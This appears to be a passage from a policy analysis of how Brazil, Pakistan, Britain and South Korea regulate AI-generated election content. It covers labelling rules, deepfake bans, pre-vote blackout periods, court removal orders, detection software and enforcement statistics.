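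The deepfake ban does not cover a still photograph of the star beside the candidate. If the star supports the candidate, the montage exception may also remove the need for a label. If the star does not, the picture conveys a false endorsement, and a complainant could rely on the general ban.

A party that showed the clip at its convention would still have to label it, even if it relied on the ruling on the simulated Jair Bolsonaro to argue that the clip isn't campaign advertising. Article 3-C applies the labelling rules to political content outside the campaign. The disclaimer at the start of the Bolsonaro video was therefore probably legally required, though it was not why the party escaped punishment.

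Article 3-C lists both the labelling rules and the deepfake ban as applying outside the campaign period. This is hard to reconcile with the majority's decision in that case to confine the ban to campaign advertising. Under the majority's reading, labels are the main specific safeguard for AI content in the months before a campaign, when parties introduce their candidates.

### The proposal to allow only technical adjustments

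One contributor to the 2026 consultation argued that labels were not enough and proposed that campaigns be allowed to use AI only to improve the technical quality of images and sound. Under the proposal, they could no longer use generative tools to create, replace or omit real elements, or to merge and overlay material to simulate words or acts that never happened.

The first part of the argument was that many of Brazil's 156 million voters do not know what a term such as "synthetic content" means, so a notice that uses it tells them little. The second was that the harm from a viral deepfake is irreversible, because a correction or removal order seldom reaches the people who saw the fake.

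The court's table doesn't name the contributor. Electoral prosecutors were preparing their own proposals at the time. In the letter *Ofício Circular nº 1/2026*, Gonçalves (2026) asked regional prosecutors for suggestions by 23 January. The Electoral Prosecutor General's office would combine these into a single submission to the court. The letter contains no proposal on AI, so it doesn't show that this proposal came from the prosecutors.

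The court recorded the proposal as "não acatada" (not accepted), again without giving a reason. The rejection seems right to me because the proposal would have gone too far, banning harmless landscapes as well as fake endorsements.

The first argument also supports a simpler remedy, a label in plain words. The second is hard to reconcile with another part of the contribution, which would have let platforms remove content only after notice from a court, because if a fake does lasting damage within hours, waiting for a judge makes it worse.

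The court still relies on disclosure for most of the campaign, but for a few days close to the vote, its March 2026 amendments forbid new AI content showing candidates or public figures, even if it is correctly labelled. Justice Nunes Marques, the rapporteur, said the aim was to exclude unwanted surprises at the most critical time. Artigo 19 (2026), a freedom-of-expression organisation, credited the court with taking up suggestions from different sectors, but found ambiguities and gaps in the new advertising rules that the electoral courts would have to resolve.

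### Pakistan's draft disclosure rules

The Election Commission of Pakistan proposed labelling rules in October 2026 as amendments to its 2023 codes of conduct for parties, media organisations and election observers. The Express Tribune's *ECP proposes rule amendments to curb AI misuse during polls* (2026) reports 12 amendments, but its figures for the three codes add up to 13. The rules were not yet binding, and the commission invited comments on the draft until 20 November 2026.

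Campaign material generated or substantially altered by AI would have to carry a "clear and conspicuous disclosure", according to Geo News' *ECP warns political parties against using AI, deepfakes to deceive voters* (2026). The word "substantially" would exempt minor edits, roughly as Brazil's list of exceptions does, but it gives campaigns less guidance about routine editing. Parties that used robocalls or cloned voices to contact voters would have to disclose the use of AI at the start of the call or message.

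Under the draft, a Pakistani party could apparently send voters a message in its leader's cloned voice, as long as the message opened with a disclosure and did not misrepresent the leader. Brazil's rules would probably forbid the same message as a deepfake if it was campaign advertising, even with the leader's consent.

Pakistan's draft also bans some deepfakes whether or not they are labelled. It covers those that create false, derogatory or defamatory likenesses or statements of candidates, party leaders and their supporters, as well as election officials, judges, members of the armed forces and other state officials. The Express Tribune describes the media version as also covering content intended to ridicule such people. On that wording, a broadcaster could break the rules with a clearly labelled satire of a general. The ban would then protect officials from mockery as well as voters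 from deception, and protecting officials is a much weaker reason to restrict speech during an election.

Two of the practical provisions go further than article 9-B. Parties and candidates would have to keep records of all the AI content they used during the election period and give the commission full details on request, which would help in disputes over whether an advertisement needed a label. The commission or another regulator could also order media organisations and platforms to take down undisclosed content or label it correctly. Labelling is a sensible remedy for content like the AI landscape, whose only fault is the missing notice.

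News organisations could use AI to write, translate, present or analyse election coverage if they disclosed this to their audiences and took responsibility for its accuracy. Three state agencies would monitor the media for unlabelled material, take action against violations and report to the commission. Neither news account mentions a specific penalty.

### Compliance and effect

About four in five of the fake street interviews that Aos Fatos found on TikTok in August 2026 carried some indication that the people in them were AI-generated. This gives a rough idea of how often political AI content is labelled, and the share is higher than one might expect from accounts with no visible link to a campaign.

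This figure is not a compliance rate, because the fact-checkers were looking for one type of video on one platform, and an unlabelled fake that looks real is easier to miss than a labelled one. "Some indication" is also a lower standard than article 9-B, which requires a notice at the start of a video as well as a watermark and an audio description. Aos Fatos gave only a combined view count, which doesn't show whether people watched or believed the labelled videos less than the unlabelled ones.

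Labelling AI content may not change what voters believe. A presentation on the 2026 elections by the Ministério Público Eleitoral, the electoral prosecution service, lists lack of time, emotion and political rivalry among the things that disinformation exploits. Each of these could lead a voter to overlook or disregard a small watermark. The contributor who wanted to restrict AI to technical adjustments made a similar point about voters' understanding, but did not measure it.

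Labelling rules could also make unlabelled content more believable. Voters who get used to seeing notices on AI content may assume that a clip without one is genuine. Psychologists call a similar problem with fact-checking labels the implied truth effect. The harm would be greatest where honest campaigns label harmless AI images, such as landscapes, while anonymous accounts post forgeries without labels.

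Reducing that risk depends on finding unlabelled material and keeping labels attached when people share content. Another contributor to Brazil's consultation proposed that platforms should run automatic detection, ask every user to declare AI content when uploading it, and preserve watermarks and metadata, the hidden data that records a file's origin, when people share a post within the platform. The contributor also wanted human reviewers to answer priority complaints within four hours. The court marked the proposal as partly accepted. Its March 2026 amendments require a reporting tool for candidates and parties, but the field for declaring AI covers only paid promotion, not ordinary posts. The amendments do not require platforms to preserve a label when someone shares a labelled video.

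## From complaint to removal

On 13 June 2026 the deputy Lindbergh Farias posted the unlabelled AI football video on Instagram. The video showed the Liberal Party's presidential hopeful on the losing side of the match, and the party complained to the TSE. A single justice ordered Instagram to take the video down within 24 hours, and the full court approved the order on 14 August. The case is a fair example of how the court handles a routine breach, because the video did not mislead anyone about how or when to vote.

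### The complaint

The video showed "Lula's team" beating its political opponents, with figures resembling Lula, Farias and Senator Flávio Bolsonaro. The caption merged the Portuguese words for family and militia into "famílicia". It also accused the "BOLSOMASTER" crowd, a name mocking the Bolsonaros over the Banco Master scandal, of wanting to hand Brazil over to organised crime. It ended by promising Brazil a sixth World Cup and Lula a fourth term.

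The TSE's judgment in the case, *Referendo na Medida Liminar na Representação nº 0601093-32.2026.6.00.0000* (2026), records the figures the Liberal Party gave for the video when it filed: 30,600 views, 2,487 likes, 448 comments and 283 shares. Farias had about 727,000 followers, so the view count was only about 4% of the follower count.

The party argued that the post was early negative advertising. It also argued that the missing label broke the transparency rules and that the resemblance to Flávio Bolsonaro brought the video close to a deepfake. It wanted the court to:

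- remove the post;
- forbid Farias to repost it or anything substantially equivalent;
- make platforms block copies automatically;
- have the content removed from all the platforms run by Meta, Instagram's owner;
- warn other platforms in advance.

### Two tests for an urgent order

Justice André Mendonça, the rapporteur, decided the request alone. Brazil's electoral courts take their test for urgent orders from article 300 of the Code of Civil Procedure. A judge can grant such an order only if the complainant is probably right about the law and waiting for the final judgment could cause harm or make that judgment useless.

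Mendonça started from the principle that electoral courts should interfere as little as possible in political debate. In his view, Farias was free to use satire, exaggeration and football metaphors, and harsh criticism of a politician deserves strong protection. He objected to the video because it showed realistic synthetic images of public figures without a clear notice that they were artificial. He thought the images could confuse part of the public, because people often watch short videos without context and with little attention.

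The missing notice was enough for a breach because the labelling rule doesn't depend on confusion. Few voters are likely to have thought Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro had really played football against each other. Mendonça also stressed how real the figures looked, although the rule does not require realism. A few weeks later, he proposed making realism part of the definition of a deepfake.

On the risk of harm, Mendonça cited how fast videos spread, how hard their effects are to reverse and how large the audience was. The evidence was the party's own count of views and followers. If tens of thousands of views are enough, almost any post by a well-known politician will meet this condition, so a request's strength will depend mostly on the legal question.

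Mendonça then granted part of the party's request. He ordered Instagram to remove the post at the web address named in the complaint within 24 hours and to tell the court what it had done. He also barred Farias from reposting or paying to promote the video, or anything substantially equivalent, without a clear AI notice. Breaching the order would bring a daily fine.

Farias could therefore repost the same video with a label and keep attacking the Bolsonaros over crime and corruption. The order was much like an instruction to label the video, except that the unlabelled version had to come down first.

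The court has set much shorter deadlines for other material. In 2022, Brasil de Fato, a news outlet, reported that the TSE had cut the time for removing false content from 24 hours to two. Platforms had only one hour during the period starting 48 hours before voting day and ending 24 hours after it, and those that missed the deadline faced fines of R$100,000 to R$150,000 an hour. Those rules targeted falsehoods about the election itself, which can do damage that a later judgment can't repair. A one-day deadline was reasonable for unlabelled content showing a football match in June.

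### Why the judge refused automatic blocking

The Liberal Party wanted platforms to block copies by hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. A platform can store the hash of a forbidden video, calculate the hash of each new upload and block any that match, without anyone having to watch them.

With the simplest kind of hash, changing one pixel produces an entirely different code, so anyone can get past the block by saving the video again at another quality. Platforms can instead use a perceptual hash, which stays similar when the picture looks similar. One common method works like this:

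1. Shrink a frame of the video to a grey grid nine pixels wide and eight high.
2. Ask of each pixel whether it is brighter than the one to its right. Eight comparisons in each of eight rows give 64 yes-or-no answers.
3. Do the same for a frame of the new upload and count how many of the 64 answers differ.
4. Block the upload if the number is below a chosen limit, such as ten.

A higher limit catches more recoloured or slightly cropped copies, but also more unrelated videos. Mirroring the picture or filming it from another screen can still defeat the method.

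A hash also compares pictures without regard to the legal circumstances. If Farias reposted the match with a small watermark, as the order allowed, it would produce nearly the same code as the original. A news report that showed the clip, or a fact-check explaining that it was artificial, might also produce a similar code. Mendonça refused for a similar reason. He reasoned that a broad block covering future posts, several platforms and unidentified copies could catch legitimate criticism, journalism and discussion of the dispute itself.

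Mendonça refused the general notice to other platforms for the same reason, although the advertising rules allow judges to order one. Both refusals were provisional, and the Liberal Party could ask again with the web addresses of particular copies, or with evidence of coordinated sharing or an attempt to get around the order.

This leaves the complainant to search for copies. A national party can afford to do that, but a candidate for a small-town council may not be able to. Still, the refusal seems right for a video whose clearest fault was a missing label. It would be harder to defend in a case like the Irish one, where a fake video showed a candidate withdrawing from the race, because nearly every copy could mislead someone about the vote.

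### How long the video stayed online

The full court approved Mendonça's order 62 days after Farias posted the video and two days before campaign advertising became lawful. Those 62 days don't measure how long the video was online, because the order applied as soon as Mendonça made it. The judgment doesn't give the date of the first order or record when Instagram complied, so the case can't show whether the court acted quickly. The post had collected its 30,600 views before the party filed its complaint.

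The vote was unanimous, but Justice Floriano de Azevedo Marques, who takes the objective reading of the deepfake ban, wrote separately that the video broke that ban as well as the labelling rule. Under Mendonça's reasoning, Farias could lawfully repost the match with a label, but under Azevedo Marques's, reposting it would be unlawful even with one.

In the full-court session, Mendonça also distinguished criticism from accusations of fact. Saying that a candidate is soft on criminals, or close to them, can be opinion, but a claim that the candidate took their money or met them can be checked and needs at least some basis in reality.

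### Fakes about a banker and a president's son

That distinction helps to explain a series of removals involving Daniel Vorcaro, the former banker behind Banco Master. In June 2026 the TSE ordered the removal of an AI-generated image that falsely associated Vorcaro with Flávio Bolsonaro, according to *Brazilian Electoral Court Orders Removal of AI-Generated Deepfake Image*, an entry in the AI incident database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In August Mendonça ordered the removal of a video of the two men on an account called "Brasil Sátira do Poder" (Brazil Satire of Power), according to the OECD's *Brazilian Electoral Court Orders Removal of AI-Generated Deepfake Targeting Flávio Bolsonaro*. This was probably the order in which he first proposed the realism test.

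Software wrote both database entries. They are only a few sentences long and give neither posting dates nor view counts, so they don't show how long the content was visible, which is also unknown in the football case. They do show that the court objected to something more serious than a missing label. The football match was obviously invented, but a picture of a candidate with a banker under investigation looks like evidence of a relationship, and a label might not correct that impression.

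The database lists the June image as a deepfake, but Brazil's deepfake ban doesn't cover still images. The reported reason, that the image spread disinformation and could mislead voters, fits the general ban better.

Sputnik Brasil's *Mídia* (2026) reports that the TSE let Lula's campaign keep advertisements about Vorcaro's relationship with the senator because they rested on real facts, but removed AI montages that put the two men in fictitious situations. The report deserves some caution because Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and was summarising an unnamed Brazilian newspaper, but the reported rulings fit Mendonça's distinction. The court also took down a synthetic video of Jair Bolsonaro asking people to vote for Lula, a rare case of a fake that favoured the other side.

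Tarde's *TSE manda apagar vídeo de Flávio Bolsonaro que associa Lulinha a desvios* (2026) reported on 22 September that the court had ordered Senator Flávio Bolsonaro to delete a deepfake about Lula's son, known as Lulinha, or pay a fine. The video linked Lulinha to the diversion of money from the INSS, Brazil's social security institute.

The deepfake ban applied even though Lulinha was not the candidate. A Tarde tagged its story as about early campaign advertising. If the tag is accurate, the video went up before the campaign opened on 16 August and had been online for more than five weeks when the paper reported the order.

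Single justices issued many of the removal orders in the presidential race, and the full court could still reverse them. Sputnik Brasil adds that specialists consulted by the Brazilian newspaper doubted that removing a post always undoes its effect, since thousands of people may see it before a judge reviews it.

### How a court establishes that content is synthetic

In the football case, Mendonça cited no expert opinion on whether AI had made the video. He issued an urgent ruling after a preliminary look, based on what his order called "apparent" use of AI. The decision was easier because the match had obviously never taken place. A recording of a mayor discussing a bribe in a hotel room is harder to judge, because such a conversation could have happened.

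In such a case a judge can use article 9-I to shift the burden of proof to the defendant, who then has to account for the use of AI and show that the information is true. The Tribunal Superior Eleitoral requires the judge to give reasons for doing so.

A campaign that made its own advertisement can usually do the first part, because it has the raw footage, the editing files and perhaps the prompts. Someone who merely reposted the clip has none of these, and an anonymous account may not answer at all. The second part suits factual claims much better than satire. If Mendonça had shifted the burden to Farias, it is hard to see how Farias could have proved the "truth" of the football match.

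Article 9-J lets electoral courts sign agreements with universities and other bodies whose staff can examine digital offences and AI. Parties and candidates can bring their own experts instead. A forensic report takes time, so it will probably matter more when a court decides whether to impose a fine than when it has a day to decide on a removal.

The TSE (2026) has also signed a technical cooperation agreement with Verifact, a Brazilian technology company known for capturing web pages and posts in a form that people can use as evidence. These captures help a complainant prove what someone posted, even if the post disappears before the hearing, but they don't prove how a video was made.

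Detection software gives a quicker but less certain answer. Developers train it on real and synthetic examples, and it scores each new file on how closely it resembles the synthetic ones. The score is less reliable when a social network has compressed the file, or when the fake comes from a newer model than the ones that produced the training examples. Even a correct result may not settle the case. If a campaign used AI to remove wind noise from a real speech, the software could correctly detect AI in a recording that needs no label.

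Even a 1% error rate would produce 30,000 false alarms if software screened three million genuine posts. The British pilot flagged only 147 of about three million posts, so its software must have been far more selective. Staff judged only about 7% of the flagged posts seriously misleading. The rest were not necessarily errors, because a post can be synthetic but harmless. The figures don't show how many misleading posts the software missed.

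Detection software is unreliable, which is a good reason to use it only to choose what people should look at and to let a judge decide what is illegal. The British government went further and treated the weakness of detection as a reason to have no ban at all. But Brazil's experience suggests that a ban can work in at least some cases without a reliable detector, because a judge can often tell from the context that a scene never happened.

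### When genuine material is called fake

Once voters know that AI can imitate anyone, a politician caught on a real recording can say it is fake. Legal scholars call this advantage the liar's dividend. There seems to be no reported ruling from Brazil's 2026 campaign in which a judge removed a genuine recording because someone called it AI-made.

A fairly similar dispute concerned Banco Master, though the video was not reported to be AI-made. On 22 September Justice Nunes Marques gave Instagram 24 hours to remove the video from the account @lulapelaverdade. The video linked Flávio Bolsonaro to the bank and to the financing of *Dark Horse*, a film about Jair Bolsonaro, and included a reference to an alleged money-laundering scheme. Lourenço (2026) points out in *Kássio tira do ar vídeo que liga Flávio ao Master* that the news site Intercept had already published audio of Flávio, a senator,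 asking Vorcaro for money to finish the film, and that Flávio had confirmed the audio was genuine.

Nunes Marques reasoned that linking a candidate to suspects or crimes without "concrete proof" could damage the candidate's honour and image. The recording proves that Flávio Bolsonaro asked for money but does not prove laundering, so there is a case for the order. But the order also removed the part of the video that was well supported. On the same day, Nunes Marques refused to remove a video in which the senator claimed that criminals had celebrated Lula's victory in 2022. The full court still had to review the removal order.

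The senator confirmed that the recording was real, so its authenticity was not in dispute. If a candidate instead called a leaked recording synthetic and asked the judge to apply article 9-I, the journalist who published it might have to prove that it was real, perhaps by revealing who recorded it. Article 9-I requires the judge to give reasons, but it does not require the candidate to offer initial evidence of manipulation. Judges could reduce the risk to journalists by asking the candidate for that evidence first, such as a flaw in the audio or proof that the candidate was elsewhere at the time.

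### Copies

Because removing one post rarely takes a video out of circulation, the March 2026 amendments extend a removal order beyond the post that prompted it. A platform that knows of the decision can become liable if it leaves up content that is identical or "substantially equivalent", in whole or in part, even without a new order.

The rule is broader than Mendonça's order in the football case. Mendonça wanted the Liberal Party to identify copies posted by other people before he decided what to do about them. Instagram had no direct order to find those copies, but it took a legal risk by leaving them up. A cautious company would probably delete them, and might use the kind of automatic matching that Mendonça had declined to require.

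The amendments don't define "substantially equivalent". A mirrored version of the football match or one with new music would surely count as equivalent. A new AI match with different players and the same caption might not, since a party can't own a football metaphor. The words "in part" could cover a ten-second excerpt in a news report, although removing the excerpt would defeat Mendonça's aim of protecting journalism. A properly labelled copy should not count when the original broke only the labelling rule.

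Some judges have gone further. Lourenço reports that in the Banco Master case, Nunes Marques banned reposts of the video, including modified versions, and ordered Instagram to hand over account details and access records that could identify the account's owner.

If a platform removes a lawful post, the person who published it can ask a court to restore it, but has to show that the post was lawful. A wrongly removed joke may therefore stay offline because its maker doesn't think it's worth a court case.

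The TSE also keeps a public repository of its decisions on falsehoods about the election itself. Judges who use their police power against false claims about the voting machines, the electoral courts or other essential parts of the process must consult the repository and follow the full court's rulings. If the TSE has already found that a video claiming to show a rigged machine is false, a local judge doesn't have to investigate the claim again. TRE-MT, the regional court of Mato Grosso, covered this duty in its 2024 training slides, which distinguish identical content from content that is only similar.

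In 2022, before Brazil had AI rules, the TSE gave itself the power to order the removal of repeated falsehoods without waiting for prosecutors or a party to complain again, Brasil de Fato reported. The duty to consult the repository does not seem to cover a video like Farias's, which attacked a candidate and made no claim about the voting process. A judge in another state who receives a complaint about a similar football video may therefore have to assess it from the beginning.

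### Private messages

None of this applies to most private conversations, because the advertising rules exempt them. The exemption includes restricted groups but doesn't set a maximum size for them. Group size mattered in a case the TSE decided on 18 June 2026.

The case came from the 2024 elections in Várzea Grande, a city in Mato Grosso. The regional court had held that posting a message in a private group is not in itself negative campaign advertising, even if the group has many members. The TSE (2026) upheld that view, with Justice Dias Toffoli as rapporteur. The words "in itself" mean the result could be different if other factors are present, such as a campaign organising the distribution.

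Even without the exemption, technical obstacles would often prevent removal from WhatsApp. It encrypts messages so that only the sender and the recipients can read them, which means the company can't compare a video in a family group with a hash on its servers. The video also has no web address that a judge can put in an order, as an Instagram post does, and no public count of views. Some of the 283 shares of the football video may have been private messages, and deleting the original post would not delete copies that people had saved and sent on.

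Channels are different because one account broadcasts to anyone who follows it. In October 2026, Justice Marco Bellizze ordered a post removed from the channel "Tropa do Flávio" (Flávio's Troop), apparently on WhatsApp, after a request from Lula's campaign. He found that the post presented facts out of context, according to *Ministro do TSE manda remover publicação em canal ‘Tropa do Flávio’* (Gullino, 2026). The choice of app may therefore matter less than whether the audience is open or restricted.

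The exemption is probably justified, because enforcing campaign rules in private chats would require someone to read the messages. But it gives supporters an obvious way around a removal order. They can copy a video from a public page and share it from group to group, where opponents are less likely to see it and complain.

### A warning within three hours

Britain's Electoral Commission is developing a system that would warn candidates about a fake instead of removing it. Software would check social media posts as they appear and pass suspicious ones to the commission's staff. If a post met the commission's threshold, staff would notify the candidate or party concerned, ideally within three hours of when the post first appeared.

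Ball reports that Rangarajan, the commission's chief executive, chose three hours because "that's the sort of time for it to go viral". India's commission also uses three hours, but as a deadline for parties to take down fake content. Rangarajan calls the British approach "perpetrator neutral", meaning the commission would not wait to find out who made the fake. Tracing that person can take weeks or months, by which time the election is usually over.

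The system would focus on claims that could undermine the running of the election, such as the fake withdrawal in Ireland. Rangarajan does not want the commission to judge what candidates say about one another, so the football video probably would not have qualified for an alert, although it was plainly unlawful in Brazil.

An alert lets a candidate publish a denial, tell journalists and report the post to the platform while it is still spreading. This could be much faster than Brazil's procedure, in which Instagram's 24-hour deadline began only after a party had found the video, filed a complaint and obtained an order. A denial can also help voters who have seen the fake in a private group that no court order reaches.

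An alert's usefulness depends on what others do next. The platform can refuse to remove the post, and the candidate's correction may not reach the people who saw it. A public denial can also draw attention to a fake that few had noticed. An alert does little when the fake helps the candidate who is alerted. A candidate has no obvious reason to correct an invented celebrity endorsement, but a Brazilian court can order its removal when a rival complains.

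The May 2026 pilot was not a hard test of these problems. Rangarajan said the ten misleading posts it found had not had a "giant effect", and doubted that the Electoral Commission was the right body to monitor social media on a large scale, because others could do it better if they shared the results.

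## Bans that apply for a fixed period before the vote

Complaints, court orders and removals all take time. If a false video appears in August, voters may still hear a correction weeks before an October election. The fake withdrawal announcement in Buenos Aires appeared on the eve of the vote, which left almost no time for a correction.

A ban for a fixed period before the vote saves time because a judge or platform only has to establish whether AI made a video, whether the ban covers that kind of content, and when someone posted it. They don't have to decide whether the video is false or harmful, so the ban also prohibits true and harmless content. It doesn't help anyone find the video sooner.

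On this reasoning, the ban should last about as long as a correction takes. Brazil's blackout, which starts 72 hours before the vote ends, roughly fits. South Korea's ban lasts 90 days for a different reason.

### South Korea's 90 days

In January 2022, South Korea's National Election Commission let campaigns use deepfake videos if they labelled them and the content was neither false nor defamatory, according to the legal newspaper Hanguk Beomnyul Ilbo (2022). When a National Assembly committee took up the subject in November 2023, it was at first inclined to keep this approach, and members discussed how AI could make campaigns cheaper.

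Korea JoongAng Daily credits Jang Dong-hyeok, a committee member who later became leader of the People Power Party, with helping change the committee's mind. Jang argued that fake videos were hard to define in law and that the potential for abuse was extensive. The committee looked at a Californian restriction covering the 60 days before an election. It chose 90 days, the same period for which an existing Korean rule bars lawmakers from publishing reports on their legislative work before a general election.

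The ban's length therefore seems to have come from an existing rule rather than from an estimate of how long it takes to correct a fake. Jang's argument doesn't explain the length either, because if lawmakers can't separate harmful fakes from harmless ones, that is equally true 91 days and 89 days before the vote.

Article 82-8 of the Public Official Election Act forbids anyone to produce, edit, distribute, screen or post AI-made sounds, images or videos that are "difficult to distinguish from reality" for election campaigning. The ban applies from 90 days before election day until election day. For the local elections of 3 June 2026, the period began on 5 March.

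The penalty is up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won. As Open Net Korea, a digital rights group, points out, the ban applies whether or not the content is true, the person shown agreed or the post carries a label. People who only share the material can also be punished. Because the clause isn't limited to new content, reposting an old, properly labelled video during the 90 days appears to be an offence.

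The ban does not cover a cartoon of a candidate, because nobody would mistake it for reality, or a realistic AI video that has nothing to do with campaigning. It does apply to ordinary supporters, and a post can break it without making a false statement. In April 2025 the commission warned voters that they could break the law by cloning the voice of a would-be candidate they liked and posting the recording with a recommendation, or by posting a deepfake with a call for someone's defeat (Hanguk Beomnyul Ilbo, 2025).

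Officials have sometimes described the ban as broader than it is. Asia Business Daily's *Fake Videos Created with 'Deepfake' Related to Presidential Election Prohibited* reported that the commission met internet companies and the industry's self-regulatory body before the 2025 presidential election, and that they shared the position that even the slightest possibility of misunderstanding made an election deepfake illegal. That is a much lower threshold than "difficult to distinguish from reality". In April 2026 the interior minister, Yun Ho-jung, said that campaigning with AI was illegal whether or not it was labelled, according to Asia Business Daily's *Prime Minister Kim* (2026). The 90 days had begun by then, so he was right that labelling made no difference, but the act doesn't ban AI cartoons or AI-written speeches. Supporters who believe such statements will probably avoid lawful content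 as well.

Before the 90 days begin, campaigns may use realistic AI material if they clearly label it as AI-generated. In December 2025, an NEC branch in North Gyeongsang Province imposed two fines of 5 million won for breaking this rule. MLex reported the fines more than five months before the vote, before the ban applied.

The ban can cover even images that accuse nobody of anything. An AI-generated picture from May 2026 showed the back of a man in a Rebuilding Korea Party jacket, carrying shopping bags through a traditional market. He looked like Cho Kuk, who was standing in a parliamentary by-election. Thousands of people had viewed the picture by the time it emerged that AI had generated it, and Cho's campaign denied making it. The picture was at most mildly flattering, but if whoever posted it wanted to win votes for Cho, posting it was still an offence with a minimum fine of 10 million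 won.

### From deletion request to prosecution

The commission's staff search social networks and run suspicious files through Aegis, a detection program developed by the National Forensic Service and the Korea Electronics Technology Institute. One official told Korea JoongAng Daily that the commission increasingly depends on the program because many videos look real to the naked eye. The official also said staff struggle to identify content in closed spaces such as group chats on KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app.

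The commission can ask the person responsible to comply with the law, issue a warning or ask the police to investigate. These measures are more severe than a deletion request but less severe than a criminal complaint.

| Action on deepfakes | April 2024, parliament | June 2025, president | June 2026, local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion requests | 384 | 10,510 | 10,319 by 27 May |
| Compliance requests | 2 | – | – |
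| Warnings | 1 | – | 32 by 20 May |
| Requests for investigation | 0 | – | 1 by 20 May |
| Criminal complaints | 0 | against 3 people | 2 by 20 May |
| People investigated by police | – | 26 | 87 |
| People referred to prosecutors | – | 3 | 26 |

A dash means there is no reported figure. The 2024 column comes from Asia Business Daily's *Illegal Election Campaigns Rampant Online... Election Commission Requests Deletion of 73,000 Cases*, and the count of deletion requests up to 27 May 2026 comes from the same outlet's *Surge in Election Campaign 'Deepfake Posts' Violations*. The three people in the 2025 column appear in OECD's *Korean Election Commission Takes Legal Action Over Deepfake Election Ads* (2025), a machine-written entry which says that the commission "charged" them. The commission probably filed a complaint instead, since it cannot bring charges.

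Deletion requests rose 27-fold between 2024 and 2025. Better and cheaper tools must explain some of the increase, but the commission was also searching more actively, having set up special response teams at its headquarters and regional offices in April 2025. The 2024 figure also covers a shorter period, because the law took effect 72 days before that election.

The 2026 figure only covers requests made up to a week before the vote. The commission had been making about 210 a day, so the 2026 total probably passed the 2025 total within another day or so.

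Deepfakes were a small part of the commission's work in 2024, accounting for 384 requests, compared with almost 73,000 under the act's general rules on online campaigning. They were also a small part of its criminal complaints in 2026. *Election watchdog vows all-out enforcement push in final stretch of local elections* (Yang, 2026) reports that the commission had filed 270 complaints over all kinds of election offences by 31 May. Only two of the complaints filed by 20 May concerned deepfakes.

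Most illegal posts seem to come down. The commission found 251,379 illegal election posts of all kinds during four national votes between 2022 and 2025, and 11,105 of them (about 4%) were still online despite its requests, according to Asia Business Daily's *Rep. Jung Heeyong*. The problem was worst on foreign platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. These figures don't separate out deepfakes or show how many posts came down before the vote, which is what matters for a ban of this kind.

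A person who thinks a deletion request was wrong can go to court, but the ruling can come years after the vote. In April 2020, two days before a general election, the Daejeon election commission asked the operator of a women's online community to delete several posts. The operator challenged the request, and in December 2025 the Supreme Court overturned a lower court's ruling and sent the case back (Supreme Court of Korea (2025), case 2023Du39601). The posts did not involve AI, but someone whose lawful satire is removed in the last week of a campaign would face the same problem.

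The police figures are final because the six-month limit for prosecuting most offences in the 2026 elections expired on 3 December. According to figures reported by Choi (2026) for the news site iNews24, the police referred 30% of the people they had investigated over deepfakes to prosecutors, close to the 32% for all election suspects. In 2025 the share for deepfakes was only 12%. Investigators may have become better at building these cases, but three referrals are too few to show whether they have.

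Even a well-known "deepfake" case may end in other charges. Jeong (2026) of the broadcaster KNN reported on 2 December that prosecutors had indicted ten people over alleged deepfakes and officials' interference in the campaign of the governor of South Gyeongsang Province. Nine face charges over payments for making promotional videos, and three over taking part in the campaign as public officials. Jeong mentions no charge under the deepfake ban.

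### The Ulsan conviction

The commission's best-known case involved a man in his fifties who was running for mayor of Nam District in the city of Ulsan. He had registered as a preliminary candidate, which in South Korea allows some campaigning before the official period. His fake news report claimed that *TIME* magazine had chosen him, and it used an AI-generated face and voice for the newsreader.

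The commission filed a criminal complaint on 9 February 2026, and he withdrew from the race two weeks later. On 3 December the Ulsan District Court announced that it had fined him 2 million won for breaking the election act. The newspaper Segye Ilbo (2026) reports that the video presented him as the magazine's cover figure, and that the complaint was the first under a clause that increases the punishment for spreading false information with deepfakes.

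That clause is separate from the 90-day ban. The commission complained 114 days before the vote, more than three weeks before the ban began, and the fine was a fifth of the minimum for breaking it. The distinction also helps to reconcile conflicting accounts of when enforcement began. MLex called the label fines of December 2025 the first enforcement of the deepfake rules, while Korea JoongAng Daily called the Ulsan complaint the first report to the police under them. If the OECD entry is right, the commission had already taken action against three people in May 2025. These accounts can all be true only if they refer to different parts of the law.

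The fine is smaller than the 5 million won that two people had to pay for leaving out a label, but it comes with a criminal conviction, while theirs were administrative penalties. Under the election act, a fine of at least 1 million won for an election offence also bars the offender from standing for office for five years after the judgment becomes final. For someone who wants to be a mayor, the ban is probably a more serious punishment than the fine.

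The case was easy to decide under a law that punishes falsehoods, because anyone could check whether *TIME* had put a local politician from Ulsan on its cover. It offers little support for banning realistic AI content that is true, but it shows how slow a criminal case can be. The conviction came almost ten months after the complaint and six months after the election. If he had posted the video on the last weekend of the campaign and won, voters would have learned the verdict long after he took office.

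### Brazil's four days

Article 9-B, paragraph 3-A of Brazil's advertising rules sets out the country's blackout. It forbids publishing, republishing or paying to promote new synthetic content that uses the image, voice or statements of a candidate or public figure, even if the content is correctly labeled.

The Tribunal Superior Eleitoral set the blackout for the 72 hours before and the 24 hours after the end of the vote ("término do pleito"). If polls in the first round closed at 17:00 Brasília time on Sunday 4 October 2026, as they did in 2022, the blackout ran from 17:00 on Thursday 1 October to 17:00 on Monday 5 October.

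Richter (2026), in *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections*, describes the first part of the ban period as the 72 hours before the election. To be safe, a campaign could have stopped on Thursday morning, 72 hours before the polls opened at 08:00 on Sunday. A run-off, held in Brazil on the last Sunday of October, would have its own four-day ban, from 22 to 26 October.

South Korea's ban ends on election day, while Brazil's also covers the count and the first reactions to it. A fake video of a losing candidate alleging fraud could do serious damage even after voting has ended.

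The word "new" keeps the blackout from emptying the internet of older material. Some invented posts show how far it reaches:

| Post | During the blackout |
|---|---|
| Labelled AI picture of a candidate outside an imaginary hospital, posted on Wednesday 30 September | Can stay online |
| A supporter's repost of that picture on Friday | Apparently lawful, because the picture isn't new |
| Labelled AI picture of the same candidate outside an imaginary school, first posted on Friday | Forbidden |
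| Labelled AI landscape with no people, first posted on Friday | Lawful |
| Labelled AI clip of an invented voter, first posted on Friday | Outside the blackout, but possibly a deepfake |
| Genuine speech by a candidate with the wind noise removed by AI, first posted on Friday | Unclear |

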